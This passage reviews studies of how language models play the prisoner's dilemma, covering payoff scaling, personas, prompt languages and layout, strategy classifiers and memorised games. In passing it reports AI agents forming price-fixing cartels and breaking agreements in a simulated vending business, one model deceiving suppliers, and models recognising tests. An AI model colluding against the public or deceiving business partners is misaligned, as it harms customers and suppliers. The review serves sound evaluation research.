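| Tewolde and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Maximize total points | Six models | 80% chance of another round | Highest payoffs, by a small margin |
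| Affonso | Claude Opus 4.6 | Rules and payoffs | Programs only | Mostly 10 announced rounds | Cooperated in 71.5% of rounds |
| Andon Labs | Claude Opus 5 | Judged solely on bank balance | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | A simulated year | Broke 11 price agreements in six games |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 30B | Maximize total points | Each other and GPT-4o | A single round | Nearly always defected |
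| Gao and Raffo | Qwen 2.5 7B | Maximize payoff | An agent without memory | 100 rounds | Cooperated in every round |

The two Gemini results are compatible because an unforgiving player can still earn the most points if its partners rarely defect first. In Yue and colleagues' tournament, the grim trigger program also scored slightly higher than tit-for-tat.

The Claude results come from different models in different situations. Opus 4.6 itself organized a cartel when it ran a vending machine, so the same model can behave very differently in an abstract game and a simulated business. It is unclear how Opus 5 would have played in Affonso's games.

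The GPT-5 results are harder to reconcile. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.4% of first rounds, before any opponent had moved, so its opponents' play can't explain those defections. GPT-5 Mini hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games, but it must have cooperated often in Yue and colleagues' tournament, where a constant defector earns only about 0.6 points a round from a grim trigger partner. One possible reason is that Affonso announced the last round, which allows backward induction, while Yue and colleagues ended games at random. Testing this would require running GPT-5 Mini with the same prompt and opponents and changing only whether the last round is known in advance. Affonso did not test the full GPT-5, so its size, its high reasoning effort or the prompt could explain why it played so differently from the smaller models.

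The always-cooperating small models are also puzzling, because Gao and Raffo told them to maximize their payoff, much as Tewolde and colleagues told their models. A longer game gives more reason to cooperate, but Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated just as much when told that its partner would keep changing. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found the same pattern in ten-round games, where five of 12 open models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, cooperated in every round and one, Qwen3 4B, never cooperated.

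Reasoning may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. When Bin Tareaf asked models to reason step by step, Qwen3 8B's cooperation fell by 99 percentage points. Tewolde and colleagues gave a similar instruction to Qwen3 30B, one of the models that defected. But Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds even without reasoning, so reasoning doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

### Changing the size of the numbers

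Multiplying every payoff by ten makes no difference in theory, because each player's best replies stay the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether it changes how language models play. They first released the study in January 2026 and collected the current version's data in August and September.

Han and colleagues had two copies of a model play suspects under interrogation for ten announced rounds, with instructions to minimize their penalties. If both cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers scaled these penalties by ten different factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

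The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rate across the ten factors. The last two columns give the effect of the persona in percentage points, calculated as the rate for "cooperative" players minus the rate for "selfish" ones.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
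| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok's cooperation rate changed the most, but not steadily. It was 27.4% at a factor of 0.01, 91.0% at 2, 65.4% at 100 and 86.5% at 1,000. The average across all five models varied by only 15 points because their rates often moved in opposite directions. Saying that "models cooperate more when stakes are higher" would therefore describe the average but not most of the models.

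The penalties were numbers with no money or other unit attached, so the experiment shows how models respond to the numbers themselves and gives little evidence of how they would act with more at risk. The largest changes came at the low end, where many penalties are fractions. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process fractions differently, or that the story and persona influence them more when the penalties look small, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

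The persona effects are stranger, because all five models cooperated more at the two smallest factors when told they were selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at the larger factors too, and Qwen's overall cooperation rate was 79.8% as a selfish player and 7.2% as a cooperative one. Han and colleagues think these two models probably took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police by confessing, rather than with an accomplice by staying silent. That would not explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini as the numbers grew.

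### The same game in five languages

For four of the five models, the numbers mattered most in English. Grok's cooperation rate in English varied by 85.5 points. The language with the highest cooperation rate differed from model to model.

A flaw in the prompts makes the languages hard to compare. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the model to maximize its reward. If a model therefore treats the penalties as rewards, the option that Han and colleagues count as cooperation earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 10 instead of 6 if the other player chooses the other option, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chooses it too, so cooperation and defection swap roles. Han and colleagues report the flaw and don't attribute the differences to language or culture.

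They took the prompts from *FAIRGAME* (2025), an earlier framework for testing models in games, and kept the flaw to stay consistent with the published procedure. *FAIRGAME* had suggested that linguistic or cultural differences might make the game harder for models to interpret in French and Arabic. The mismatched goal is another possible explanation, at least for Arabic.

### Layout, order and life stories

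Changing a prompt's format without adding information can change how often a model cooperates. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described a strategic, payoff-maximizing player in ordinary prose, as a list or as a table. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate in ten-round games differed by 76 percentage points between two of these layouts, while another model's rate differed by only one point. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two moves, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 points from 85%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 40 points from 94%.

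Such large effects are not universal. Bin Tareaf found a statistically significant change in 8 of 71 comparisons across the games he studied when he only rearranged or reformatted information, and in 56 of 111 when he changed the prompt's information or instructions. For example, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B never cooperated when given a self-interested persona, although they had otherwise cooperated in every round.

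More elaborate personas had less effect in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, July 2026). Four small open models each took on 20 Portuguese characters, such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain and a teacher who keeps her word. They talked with GPT-4.1 Mini before each move and played 15 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated throughout most games whatever their character, while Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 varied more.

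Leon and colleagues report that "analytical" characters exploited their partner most. But this group contained only two characters, and each played eight games, one for each combination of four models and two temperatures. Ministral also often revealed its move in the conversation, so its partner could know it in advance. The experiment gives better evidence of a difference between models than between types of character.

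### How a program names a strategy

Han and colleagues also wanted to know which rules the models followed. Their program compares each ten-round game with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. It replays the game and checks which strategies would have made the same moves. If only one fits, the program assigns that label. Often several fit, because ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit all but always defect.

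A small neural network chooses among the strategies that fit, or among all four if none does. Han and colleagues trained it on simulated games, so they could check its answers against the known strategy. It was right 98.5% of the time when the simulated players made few or no mistakes, 93.6% when they made mistakes in 10% of moves, and 81.1% when they made mistakes in 20%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from the nearest strategy in roughly two of ten moves, close to the 20% mistake rate in the simulations.

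Most labels for conditional strategies are therefore guesses. Across the dataset, 94.6% of games labeled tit-for-tat and 97.1% of those labeled win-stay, lose-shift fit none of the four strategies exactly, so Han and colleagues treat a label as indicating only which strategy the play resembles.

An exact fit can also be misleading, because the list leaves out grim trigger. If a grim trigger player's partner defects once, in the fourth round, and then cooperates until the end, the player defects from the fifth round on. Win-stay, lose-shift would make the same moves, because defecting against a cooperative partner earns a high score. The program would therefore label the player win-stay, lose-shift without indicating any uncertainty.

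Leon and colleagues do include grim trigger, but their published rule is too broad. It labels a player as grim trigger if the player opens with cooperation and, after at least one of its partner's defections, defects in every remaining round. If the partner defects in the last round, no rounds remain, so the second condition is met automatically. A player who cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds could therefore count as grim trigger.

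### Remembered games and recognized tests

A model may reproduce an experiment's published result because its training data described the experiment. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to studies in which populations of models appear to develop social conventions. Behavior alone can't settle the question, because a model that works out a convention may act the same as one that reproduces it from training data.

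Researchers often disguise the game to make what models remember from training less useful. Gao and Raffo turned the prisoner's dilemma into a choice between blue and yellow, and Pal and colleagues used L and R. But the payoffs still have the same structure, so a model can recognize the game without its name. In *Framing the Game* (2025), older Claude, Llama and GPT-4 models had to justify their decisions in various scenarios. Depending on the model, 16.5% to 70.5% of the justifications mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. A model can recognize the game without mentioning it, so these figures may underestimate how often models recognized it.

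A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf made cooperation the better move in every round of the repeated dilemma, including the last. Three of ten models still defected in the final round, as though they were playing the standard game.

He applied the same idea to the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers below about a third. In the changed version, the responder earned 40 points for rejecting an offer, so it should have rejected anything lower. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it used the human threshold. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points instead of taking 40. The only model in the group trained to reason, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, was also the only one to set its threshold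 correctly.

Memory therefore explains some of the mistakes, but some models seem not to respond to the payoffs at all. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so these results don't show how much current frontier models rely on memory.

Recognizing a famous game is also different from believing that nothing real is at stake. A model could recognize a prisoner's dilemma in an actual business negotiation, or suspect a test in a game it has never seen. The agents in the vending machine simulation knew it was a simulation. To measure the effect of this knowledge, researchers need to keep the task and payoffs the same and change only the signs that it is a test.

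### From one experiment to real work

A high cooperation score can lead a reader to five conclusions, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. This model cooperated under this prompt.
2. It has a stable disposition to cooperate.
3. Other models in its family share that disposition.
4. Two such agents will reach a high-trust equilibrium in real work.
5. That outcome will be good for people.

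Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should check more design choices the stronger their claims are. In their view, exploratory results need modest checks, explanations of why something happens need more, and policy advice needs the most.

#### This model cooperated under this prompt

The record of moves supports this directly. GPT-4o, for example, chose the cooperative option in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' opening rounds. But a move counts as cooperation only if the model understood it that way. A habit of choosing the first option can look like cooperation, and one wrong word in a prompt can reverse the meaning of a move, as in the Arabic and Chinese prompts.

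Researchers can largely answer this objection by shuffling the options, as Affonso did, and by asking the model about the rules, as Fontana and colleagues did. They also need to record the exact model version, because developers can replace the model behind an undated name. Han and colleagues moved one model's results to their supplement because its name was undated and marked as a preview.

#### The model has a stable disposition

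If cooperation reflects a disposition, it should appear in more than one game, and Affonso's data offer some evidence that it does. Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperated often, scored 0.66 on an index of trust from other games, while GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03. But cooperation did not predict how much a model demanded in negotiations, so it doesn't seem to be part of a general tendency to be generous.

The 76-point effect of layout on GPT-5.2 and Grok's swings with the size of the numbers are hard to reconcile with a stable disposition. A disposition could still include how a model responds to different situations, and some models respond much less to irrelevant changes. Claude Haiku 4.5's average moved by only eight points across the ten factors, but over the same range the effect of its persona went from −22 to +21 points. Its average looks stable partly because these opposite effects cancel out.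 Researchers can therefore call a model stable only with respect to the changes they have tested. Affonso planned tests with cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale.

#### Its family shares the disposition

The best evidence that models in the same family cooperate at similar rates is that all four frontier Claude models in Affonso's games cooperated in 69% to 71.5% of rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in only about 40%, though partly because its opponents were less cooperative. Two Gemini models differed more clearly in the stakes experiment, which tested both under the same conditions. At the two smallest stakes factors, telling the model that it was cooperative raised cooperation by 57.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 45.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

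Tested models that were released close together and trained in similar ways may share a disposition, as the frontier Claude models seem to, but a claim about the family doesn't extend to its next release. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to form cartels, although Claude Opus 5 formed them. Affonso has published the games and data, so others can test each new model in the same way.

#### Two such agents will reach high trust in real work

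Different models can sustain cooperation in experiments. In Pal and colleagues' games without a fixed end, all 15 pairings cooperated throughout. In *CoopEval*, repeating the prisoner's dilemma achieved 77% of the possible gain. But a high-trust equilibrium also requires each agent to respond to defection, and agents in real work will make mistakes that look like defection. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 never recovered from a bad opening in their printed games.

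Another reason for doubt is that, in all five models Han and colleagues tested, a player's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. Two such agents may keep cooperating out of habit and do little to deter a partner that starts to exploit them.

Part of this pattern may come from combining games played under different personas. If a model played half its games as a persona that always cooperates and half as one that always defects, its last move would perfectly predict its next, even though neither persona responds to earlier moves. Analyzing each persona separately would show how much of the pattern remains.

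Real work need not depend on the agents' dispositions alone, because companies can use contracts, keep records and have people step in when something goes wrong. In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediators raised cooperation even among models that defected without them. This is a good reason to expect cooperation where such rules are enforced, but enforcement also makes the agents' trust in each other less important. Predicting what would happen without enforcement would require long trials on real tasks, with mistakes introduced on purpose and an occasional dishonest partner.

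#### The outcome is good for people

If each agent works for a person or company and nobody else is affected, their cooperation benefits those they represent. When the agents' gain harms outsiders, as in the vending machine cartels, a higher cooperation score can mean a worse result for the public.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to collude, which suggests that agents may be able to tell the two cases apart, but it also deceived its suppliers. To support a claim about people's welfare, an experiment would have to count the gains and losses of customers, suppliers and anyone else affected, as well as the players' scores.
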